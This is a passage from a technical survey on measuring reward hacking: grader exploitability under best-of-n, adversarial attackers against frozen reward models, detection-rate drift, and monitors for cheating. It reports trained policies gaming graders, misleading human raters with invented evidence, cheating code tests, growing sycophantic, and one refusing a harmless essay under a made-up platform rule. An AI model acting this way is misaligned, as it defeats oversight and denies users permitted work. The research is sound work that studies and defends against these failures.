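| 511 | 5.24 | 60% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 37% | 63% |

Accuracy peaks at 99.1% at n = 7, which is the most that selection with this grader can achieve. Beyond that, more selection lowers accuracy, and by n = 511 selection is no better than taking the first answer. Exploits were already becoming more common before n = 7, but the improvement in the other answers hid their effect on accuracy.

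The grader here accepts every right answer, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the share of right answers equals the exploit share. This gap grows by about 2 percentage points per nat between n = 1 and n = 64, and by about 21 percentage points per nat between n = 64 and n = 1,000. If the gap is still growing quickly at the largest n tested, testing a larger n would probably reveal far more exploits.

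Under the working definition, exploitability is the highest false-acceptance mass at any n within the budget. For this policy, the grader's exploitability is 6.2% under best-of-n with up to 64 samples and 63% with up to 1,000. The definition uses the highest value because curves don't always move in one direction. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a classification by Khalaf and colleagues in which the gold score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An exploit that scores well but not best could produce the last shape, since it becomes common at moderate n and then disappears.

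If the gold label is a score instead of a verdict, the gap also depends on the units. Wahi gives the example of a grader that adds a constant to every true score. The gap may be large, but the grader ranks all outputs correctly, so selection can't exploit it. It is therefore better to report how much the gap has grown since n = 1, after putting both scores on a common scale.

### Why the end of the curve is hard to predict

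A pool will usually miss outputs that the policy rarely writes. If an exploit never appears among 8,192 responses to a prompt, the 95% upper confidence bound on its frequency for that prompt is still about 0.04%. Pooling all one million responses in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues would lower this bound to about 0.0003%, but only for exploits that are equally likely on every prompt.

Extending the curve beyond the pool means guessing how the grader's rarest errors behave. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the grader's score as the gold score V plus an error X. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose V and X are independent, and we keep only outputs whose total score exceeds a threshold t, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. They prove two results about what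 happens as t rises, with some technical conditions:

- If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V of the kept outputs returns to the starting policy's average.
- If X is light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit.

When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high total usually comes from one enormous error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. Two graders could therefore have similar curves up to n = 1,000 and very different ones at larger n.

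Heavy tails also make limits on divergence less effective. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t², so that errors above 1,000 occur in one output in a million. A policy that raises their share to 1% adds at least 10 to its average score with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Raising the share of errors above a million to 0.001% also adds at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Best-of-n would need around a trillion samples to find one of these larger errors. A training run might never find one either, but low divergence alone wouldn't prevent it from exploiting them.

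Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The researchers also ran an automated search for high-scoring token sequences. Outputting the best sequence 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.026, far less than ordinary selection could gain at the same divergence.

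This evidence is reassuring about those models but doesn't settle how their curves continue. The researchers measured total scores, not errors, and 16,000 samples can miss rare failures. Independence is also doubtful in practice. A grader whose scores lie between 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails, yet selection can still fail badly if the grader's largest errors occur on wrong answers, as the table with the rare exploit shows. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes auditing a reward model before deployment by checking how well it is calibrated among its highest scores, as a warning of reward hacking in best-of-n. This audit still requires independent gold labels.

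### Selection compared with training

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. For a single rare exploit, however, the two can be far apart. The table returns to the exploit that starts at 0.1% and outscores everything else. The last column gives the largest share it could have in any policy with the same divergence:

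| n | Divergence by the formula | Share under best-of-n | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 90% |

Most of the divergence in best-of-16 comes from moving from average outputs to good ones. A trained policy could in principle use all of its divergence to exploit the grader. The best-of-16 result, at 1.84 nats, is therefore not an upper limit on exploitation by a policy trained to the same divergence.

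Real training is much less efficient than this limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the grader's score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. The grader's score is therefore a better basis than KL divergence for comparing a best-of-n curve with a training run, even though the curves don't match exactly.

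Training can also make an exploit found on one prompt more common on others, which best-of-n can't do because it doesn't update the policy.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-n Optimization* (2026), by Gould and colleagues, uses selection as a low-compute stand-in for debate training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each critique and estimated the chance that the solution was right. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers used best-of-m to favour the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most. They gave each solution its expected score against that critic and then applied best-of-n to the solutions.

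Without a critic, stronger selection on coding problems raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct solutions. On a set of visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic stopped the decline on the coding problems. Selecting for stronger critiques made no detectable difference overall, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough.

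By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary training runs that debate with a critic that did not train alongside the policy was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They concluded that the critic and the policy must train together.

The studies used different tasks, models and judges, so they don't isolate the effect of replacing training with selection. But a plausible reason for the difference is that training can make a rare trick much more common than selecting from a few answers can. Best-of-10, which Arcadia Alignment mostly used, can make a trick at most ten times as common, while the policy trained by Kenton and colleagues eventually put comments imitating an approving judge in almost every answer. A critic that handles the starting policy's usual mistakes may fail once the policy has learned a new trick and the critic hasn't adapted.

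Arcadia Alignment argues that success under best-of-n is necessary but not sufficient for a method to work in training, and acknowledges that selection can't show what the policy would learn across questions. More rounds also make the approach expensive. Adding 20 rebuttals to each critique brought the total to about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. A best-of-n curve costs far less for a grader that judges each output once. A high false-acceptance mass at small n is a strong reason not to train against that grader, but a low mass is much weaker evidence of safety, because the policy may learn to write exploits that were too rare to appear in the pool.

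## Adversarial training against a frozen grader

Best-of-n sampling can't show what a policy would learn to write, so researchers can also copy the policy and train the copy to get wrong outputs past the frozen grader. At regular intervals, they draw outputs from the copy on new prompts, compare the grader's verdicts with gold labels and calculate the false-acceptance mass. The highest value within each training budget is the estimate of exploitability at that budget. For example, the estimate might be 10% at the start, 15% within 50 training steps and 60% within 300.

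The researchers discard the copy afterwards. If the attack succeeds, they can repair the grader before the real policy trains against it.

### What the attacker earns

The simplest attack uses the grader's score as the copy's reward, as normal training does, and shows what a normal run with the same recipe would probably find. An explicitly adversarial reward is given only for wrong answers that the grader accepts, so training searches for the worst case within the budget.

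The Start policy from the earlier examples shows how much this matters. Out of every 100 answers, the grader accepts 48 right ones and 10 wrong ones. If the reward is the grader's score, all 58 earn the same reward, so only 17% of the rewarded answers are exploits. In a large GRPO group, each of the 58 has an advantage of 0.85. If only accepted wrong answers earn a reward, every rewarded answer is an exploit with an advantage of 3, and right answers have an advantage of −0.33.

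However, this adversarial reward requires a gold label for every answer in training. That is practical in maths, but on many other tasks researchers need a substitute.

### Provers trained to be wrong

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school maths problems with known answers. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and instructed a larger model, the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded the helpful prover for convincing the verifier of correct solutions and the sneaky prover for convincing it of wrong ones. In each new round, they trained a fresh verifier on data that included the previous provers' solutions.

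The two roles shared one set of weights, which might have held the sneaky prover back. The researchers therefore also froze each verifier and trained separate attackers against it, with three different rewards. Here V is the verifier's score and V′ is V minus the average score of the attacker's solutions to the same problem:

| Attack | Reward for a wrong solution | Reward for a right solution |
|---|---|---|
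| Score only | V | V |
| Gated score | V | −2, lower than practically any score |
| Relative score | V′ if positive, otherwise −1 | −V′ if V′ is positive, otherwise −1 |

The score-only attack counted as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. For the other two attacks, 95% of the solutions had to be wrong, and those wrong solutions had to score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

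Larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, the score-only and relative attacks kept succeeding until round 4. When it had a hundredth, no attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 training steps. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. This may be because a similar model can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, although poor settings could also explain it.

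In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly retrained verifiers on the solutions from score-only attacks. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit with those attacks, but only sometimes became more resistant to the other two. A grader that resists ordinary reward maximisation may therefore still fail against an adversarial reward.

The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. In early rounds, its solutions often contained several obvious errors, but in later rounds the only error might be one phrase of the problem translated into the wrong equation.

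This work was mainly meant to make correct solutions easier to check, and the helpful prover's solutions did become easier to check. But the prover was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss in accuracy known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the task between a solver trained for correctness and a translator that rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. It reports stable training without a legibility tax.

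### Rewarding disagreement between reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the gold label with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores poorly:

R_adv = R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T
R_adv = R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, so an attack has to score higher than a typical answer. C is a constant that makes the reward in the second line always lower than in the first. When R₁ is below T, the attacker can only gain by raising R₁. Above T, lowering R₂ by one point increases the reward λ times as much as raising R₁ by one point.

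The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer that both models score at 1 gets a reward of −9, while an answer with scores of 0.5 and −3 gets 30.5. A reward for disagreement alone would also favour answers that both models score highly but differently. In an ablation, giving both models equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

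This method assumes that answers with high disagreement are bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested the assumption with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among the starting policy's answers and −0.70 among the attacker's. Disagreement was therefore useful for finding extreme failures but not for judging ordinary answers.

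An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer above a comparison answer and the gold standard scored it below. A stricter test required the attacker's answer to score above average with the target but at least 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold standard. On 128 test prompts, Adv-RM passed the stricter test every time. Ordinary reward maximisation passed it 1.3% of the time, even after three times as many training steps as it took to produce the best policy.

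These percentages are not false-acceptance masses, because Adv-RM generated four answers for each prompt and submitted the one with the most disagreement. A single random answer from the attacker might succeed less often.

The researchers then attacked three public reward models that had high scores on *RewardBench*. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded according to different judges:

| Target | Ordinary training, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge |
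|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a list of known exploits for one grader may not help much in testing another.

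To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to its training data as rejected answers and trained a new version from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Ordinary policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before quality fell below the starting level. In the synthetic experiments, the best quality these policies reached rose only slightly, so the repair mostly delayed reward hacking.

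The repaired model's *RewardBench* score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark barely reflected its improved robustness. The whole procedure used 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as normal training.

### A hacker and an auditor

Two reward models trained on similar data may share a bias, in which case they will agree about some bad answers and Adv-RM will miss them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replaced the second reward model with an auditor. This is a small network that reads the frozen reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The attacking policy, called the hacker, maximises the average of

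R + λ · log A

minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy.

R is the reward model's score. The term λ · log A penalises the hacker for getting caught. It is zero when the auditor is certain that an answer is genuine and becomes very negative as A approaches zero. With λ = 0.5, as in the experiments, an answer loses 0.05 points when A is 0.9 and 2.3 points when A is 0.01. The divergence penalty, with β = 0.1, discourages text that no longer resembles normal language.

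The auditor learns to tell exploits from genuine answers using examples of both. The genuine examples are the preferred answers in human preference data. For each prompt, the difference between the activations of the preferred and rejected answers gives a direction of improvement. The method labels a hacker answer as an exploit if it outscores the preferred answer without moving in that direction. As the auditor improves, the hacker has to find exploits that the auditor doesn't yet recognise.

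The hacker's reward doesn't require its answers to be bad, and an excellent answer also gets a high R and a high A. The yield of verified exploits was 0.71, but it dropped to 0.44 when the hacker instead maximised R multiplied by a power of A, which drew it towards good answers.

That product works better for training the real policy. Beigi and colleagues froze the auditor and used R · A² as the reward, or R · A³ for programming tasks. With the square, an answer keeps 81% of its reward if A is 0.9 but only 4% if A is 0.2. Here are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

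| Training method | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward reduced by the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

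Retraining on the hacker's answers worked better than Adv-RM, which suggests that the hacker found more relevant flaws. Using the auditor throughout training worked even better, but the policy still cheated on code tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The reward model and the auditor together form a new grader, which needs its own test with a fresh attacker.

Adversarial training can change a hacker's behavior outside the task it trains on. When one hacker was trained only to cheat at code tests, its sycophancy rate also rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Measuring false acceptance only on the attacked task could therefore underestimate the damage.

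### Losing to a weaker player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a strong system can have a severe weakness. They froze KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and trained an adversary by playing it against KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The adversary won 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play far better than any human.

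The same adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large circular group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically over 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating of strength could predict all three results. High general capability therefore doesn't rule out severe exploitability in a grader. A policy that is poor at the task might still learn to exploit a grader that is excellent at it.

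An earlier adversary used a simpler trick that got KataGo to pass too soon when it played without search. The attack took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo and worked 99.9% of the time. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. But when they repeated the whole attack against the patched program, they found the circular weakness.

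KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with circular groups. The old adversary then lost almost every game, but after more training it won 47% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested stronger defences. One defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat nearly all of the earlier adversaries when it could search. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, won 81% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman search setting. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

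### When an attack fails

An attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability, as Wang and colleagues note about adversarial policies. A failed attack may therefore mean that the grader is robust or that the search was weak.

The nine rounds of Go training show that a weak search for exploits can make a defence look strong. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary did relatively poorly against the version of KataGo it had trained to beat. But the final adversary beat every version, including those three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three versions were no more robust than the last one. The earlier adversaries had got stuck in local minima, strategies that no small change could improve.

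This also makes the end of the Adv-RM experiment hard to interpret. After two rounds of repairs, the attack used in the experiment stopped working on the reward model, but a differently designed attack, or the same one from a different starting point, might still have succeeded.

A search can also fail because it never has an early success to reinforce, as probably happened in the chess experiments of Timbers and colleagues. A new adversary would almost never beat KataGo, so Wang and colleagues started theirs against early, weaker versions. Once it won often enough, they moved to stronger versions, and later to deeper search. Someone testing a grader could similarly start with a low acceptance threshold and raise it as the attacker improves.

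A defence that doesn't stop an attack may still increase the effort it takes. Wang and colleagues found that after KataGo's defensive training, attackers needed more computing power for each percentage point of wins. The effort needed to reach a given false-acceptance mass is therefore worth reporting along with the final value.

### Controls for a credible test

An attack is easier to interpret with five controls. One is a deliberately flawed grader that the attack must be able to break. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real grader isn't evidence that the real grader is robust. The planted flaw shouldn't be too easy to find. A run with 300 steps and 256 outputs per step samples 76,800 outputs. Even without reinforcement, a flaw that the starting policy triggers once in 1,000 outputs would appear about 77 times, while one it triggers once in a million would probably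 never appear. Breaking a grader with the more common flaw is therefore little evidence that the attack could find the rarer one. In the prover-verifier experiments, the round-0 verifier served a similar purpose, since attacks broke it.

Training a policy with the gold label as the reward shows how much the grader's error rate changes when nothing rewards false acceptance, which lets researchers separate that change from exploitation. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correctness, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging them. A grader could likewise start making more mistakes without any adversarial training.

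The attack also needs several random seeds, because any one run may get stuck. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a serious exploit, three runs will all miss it 34% of the time, and ten runs 3% of the time. Researchers should report the run that exploits the grader most as well as the average, since training the real policy might lead to the same exploit.

A stated limit on divergence from the starting policy makes the result specific to that policy. Without one, the attacker may turn into a very different model. Researchers should measure the divergence each run reaches rather than rely only on a chosen penalty such as β = 0.1, because the same penalty can allow different amounts of divergence with different graders.

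The gold labels for the final measurement should come from a source that played no part in the attacker's reward. Suppose the labels come from a program that marks some right answers wrong because it misreads their format. An attacker rewarded for answers that the grader accepts and the program marks wrong could learn to write right answers in that format. The measured false acceptance would rise without any real exploitation. Errors in the gold labels can also hide exploitation. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, human judges counted 83% of Adv-RM's attacks as successful, but Llama 405B counted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may deceive AI judges too.

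### Would a real policy find these exploits?

Some evidence supports the objection that adversarial rewards may lead the attacker to bizarre outputs that the real policy would never write. In the Adv-RM experiments, policies that trained for too long on the ordinary reward often still wrote good answers, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A 100% attack success rate would have predicted those runs very poorly. KataGo's circular weakness also seems to have gone unexploited for about three years of public use.

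But ordinary training can also lead to bizarre outputs. Even without an adversarial reward, the policy that Huang and colleagues trained against a fine-tuned verifier learned to answer maths problems with a single bracket. The flaws that Adv-RM found also seem relevant to ordinary training, since repairing them delayed reward hacking there. Part of that benefit may come from simply showing the reward model more kinds of bad answer, because adding randomly chosen answers from other prompts also helped.

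An exploit can also become much easier to use once someone has found it. One of the Go researchers, an expert player, learned the circular strategy from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. If a policy's training data describes a grader's flaw, the policy may start to exploit that flaw even if it would have been unlikely to find it by chance.

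Researchers can therefore run both attacks and report the results separately. The result with the ordinary reward is a forecast for a planned training run, while the result with the adversarial reward is more relevant to longer runs, other training recipes and people who deliberately look for flaws. Researchers can also measure the starting policy's exposure to each type of exploit that the adversarial run finds, which helps show whether ordinary training would reach it.

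## How often the grader catches the exploits a policy finds

A dedicated attack estimates what a policy could learn to get past a grader. Researchers can also measure how well the grader catches the policy's wrong outputs during an ordinary training run. They sample outputs from the current policy, obtain gold labels for them and calculate the share of wrong outputs that the grader rejects. This detection rate often falls during training even when the grader is unchanged.

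### Detection rate and false-acceptance mass

For one policy at one checkpoint (a saved stage of training), the grader's detection rate is its specificity on that checkpoint's own outputs:

rejected wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs = 1 − FPR

The denominator includes every wrong output because an exploit is, by definition, an output that the grader has already accepted.

The false-acceptance mass can fall while the detection rate gets worse. Suppose a policy's wrong answers drop from 60% to 20% during training, while the FPR rises from 20% to 50%. If the grader accepts 90% of right answers throughout, every 100 answers break down like this:

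| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | 12 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 48/60 = 80% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False-acceptance mass | 12% | 10% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 12/48 = 25% | 10/82 = 12% |

The mass fell because the policy now solves more problems, but the grader misses half of the remaining mistakes. If the policy moves on to harder problems and gets 60% of them wrong, and the grader still misses half of those mistakes, the mass will be 30%.

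Moya and colleagues call the measure in the last row the hacked share. The hacked share can fall while the mass grows. For example, if the grader's acceptance rate rises from 40% to 80% and the hacked share falls from 25% to 20%, the mass grows from 10% to 16%. They therefore judge a remedy by whether it lowers the mass.

Other studies use different names. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests verifier programs before training, reports the false-acceptance mass as an "exploit rate". *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses an "overclaim fraction", the share of grading criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but a stronger judge rejects. Two published rates are comparable only if they have the same denominator.

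### Why detection gets worse when the grader stays the same

Suppose the wrong answers in the table are of two kinds, and the grader's acceptance rate for each kind never changes:

| Kind of wrong answer | Grader accepts | Number before training | Number after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slips | 10% | 48 | 4 |
| Unproven claims | 60% | 12 | 16 |
| FPR over both kinds | | 12/60 = 20% | 10/20 = 50% |

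Training removed most of the slips, which the grader usually catches, and made the unproven claims slightly more common. This is a selection effect, because mistakes that the grader catches earn low rewards and become rarer, so the grader misses a growing share of those that remain.

If a grader always gives the same verdict on the same output, the best policy under a KL penalty makes every accepted answer to a prompt e^(1/β) times as likely relative to every rejected one. The odds that a wrong answer gets accepted grow by the same factor. An FPR of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so a factor of 4 (a β of about 0.72) raises it to even odds, or an FPR of 50%. This reweighting can only raise the false-acceptance mass. The mass fell in the example because the policy also learned to solve more problems.

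Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed this drift with verifiers whose rules stayed fixed. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, so the gold labels were exact. They calculated the FPR at each step from the policy's 256 training answers. When a verifier flips verdicts at random, the FPR stays constant. But when the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, the FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, and learning stalled.

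Other verifiers in the study accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy added it to otherwise normal solutions, and when it was "python", the policy wrote code-like text followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports final accuracies of 64.3% for the "Certainly" run and 0.6% for the "python" run, compared with 85.6% for an error-free verifier. If nearly every answer contained the word by the end of training, the detection rate was close to zero in both runs, but the mass of wrong answers accepted was about 36% in the first run and 99% in the second.

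The false positive rate before training predicted these outcomes poorly. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted errors asymmetrically around the right answer made accuracy collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate only made accuracy level off too early.

A grader's detection rate can fall for reasons other than exploitation. A policy that learns to solve the easy problems makes its remaining mistakes on hard ones, where the grader may be less reliable. Zhou and colleagues also found that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch, even without training against the grader. To isolate exploitation, researchers can compare detection rates on the same questions before and after training and add a control run with the gold label as the reward.

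### Human raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used both of these checks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

Grading during training was automated. A reward model trained on human judgements, either of this task or of general conversations on Chatbot Arena, graded the answers to the questions. For the programs, the policy earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

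The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The raters did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Raters' FPR before | Raters' FPR after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
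| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The FPRs cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the loss of easy questions did not cause the rise. Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, while the share of correct outputs barely changed, so the false-acceptance mass almost certainly rose too. When the researchers trained policies on correctness instead, the remaining wrong outputs misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the rise.

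After training, the policy invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. Its wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote, even though the policy had never seen those tests. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) but made more mistakes.

Exploits of an automatic grader can also work on people who took no part in training. Human review is therefore not a fully independent check on a reward model that imitates human judgements. But the policies were small by today's standards, and experts without a time limit would probably have caught more of the mistakes.

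### Criteria that stronger judges reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges as the reference. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a verifier marked as met. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in the weak-verifier runs and GPT-OSS-120B in the strong-verifier runs. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but did not influence training.

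Every 25 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 prompts per subject. They calculated the share of criteria that all three panel members rejected, among those the verifier marked as met at that checkpoint but not at the previous one.

| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

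The denominator of these figures contains only newly accepted criteria, so they are not detection rates or false-acceptance masses. Suppose that between two checkpoints the policy meets 50 more criteria, and the verifier newly accepts those 50 plus 100 of the 1,000 that the policy still doesn't meet. The share of new acceptances that are false is 100/150, or 67%, even though the verifier rejects 90% of the unmet criteria. Some of the rise with the weak verifier may therefore come from the policy making fewer genuine gains, especially since the panel's scores levelled off in those runs.

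The policy trained with the weak verifier also got worse on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations, where it peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its improvement to the end. With the weak verifier, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise in rejected criteria as the 7-billion-parameter policy. This fits Wang's finding that the judge mattered more than the size of the policy.

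A check before training ranked the two verifiers correctly but understated the difference between them. On the starting policy's answers, the weak verifier wrongly accepted 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong one, a two- to fourfold difference. During training, the weak verifier produced about seven times as many wrong acceptances as the strong one. These ratios are only roughly comparable because the first count used the panel's majority vote and the second required all three members to reject.

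The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrong acceptances by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer satisfied only part of a criterion. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but imprecise. These proportions barely changed during training, which is some evidence against the selection account, since it predicts a shift towards the mistakes a verifier misses most often. But selection could still operate within each category. The counts also leave out the mistakes the verifier caught, so they can't show whether those became rarer.

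Running a panel of three large judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as the panel's scores improved. In every run, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The difference can help decide when to stop training, but it doesn't identify which answers the verifier wrongly accepts.

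### Benchmarks for hack detectors

Developers can also add a monitor to check for cheating in the outputs a grader accepts. For a monitor, "false positive" usually means flagging an honest output, which this section calls a false alarm.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested monitors on records of 517 coding sessions, of which 249 were honest and 268 contained cheats of 54 types. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it compared several. These are macro-F1 scores, although the paper calls them detection rates. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro-F1 averages it over the cheating and honest classes. Flipping a coin would score about 50% on this mix of sessions. Comparing sessions seems to help, but macro-F1 doesn't show what share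 of the cheats the model caught.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model that received the task, a record of the agent's actions and the final result, but no records of what happened on the host computer. On a small sample, it missed 65% of the exploits and raised false alarms on 62.5% of the honest runs.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions for Deshpande and colleagues, and engineers reviewed them, so the cheats did not come from a policy training against a grader. Results on such cheats may not carry over to exploits that a policy finds in training. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had an AUC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from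 Wen and colleagues' own policy.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares monitors more fairly by setting each one's threshold so that it flags 5% of honest outputs in each environment. The share of alarms that are correct still depends on how often the policy cheats. At this threshold, a monitor that catches 60% of cheats is correct in 11% of its alarms when 1% of outputs are cheats, and in 92% when half are.

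### When the reference misses the same exploits

All of these measurements depend on the reference that supplies the gold labels. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong and the grader accepts 20 of those, so its true detection rate is 50%. The table shows the measured rate if the reference overlooks some of the wrong answers but makes no other mistakes:

| Wrong answers that the reference overlooks | Measured detection rate | Measured false-acceptance mass |
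|---|---|---|
| None | 20/40 = 50% | 20% |
| A quarter of all wrong answers, at random | 15/30 = 50% | 15% |
| Half of those the grader accepts | 20/30 = 67% | 10% |
| All of those the grader accepts | 20/20 = 100% | 0% |

If the reference misses exploits at random, the measured detection rate doesn't change, but if it misses the same exploits as the grader, the grader looks better than it is. A reference that wrongly rejects correct answers can make the grader look worse than it is.

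The result in Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges is close to the last row of the table. After training against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, a Llama policy refused even a request for an essay on good habits. It made up a platform rule that banned the request, wrote text that appeared to end the response, and then praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this exploit. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the same policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

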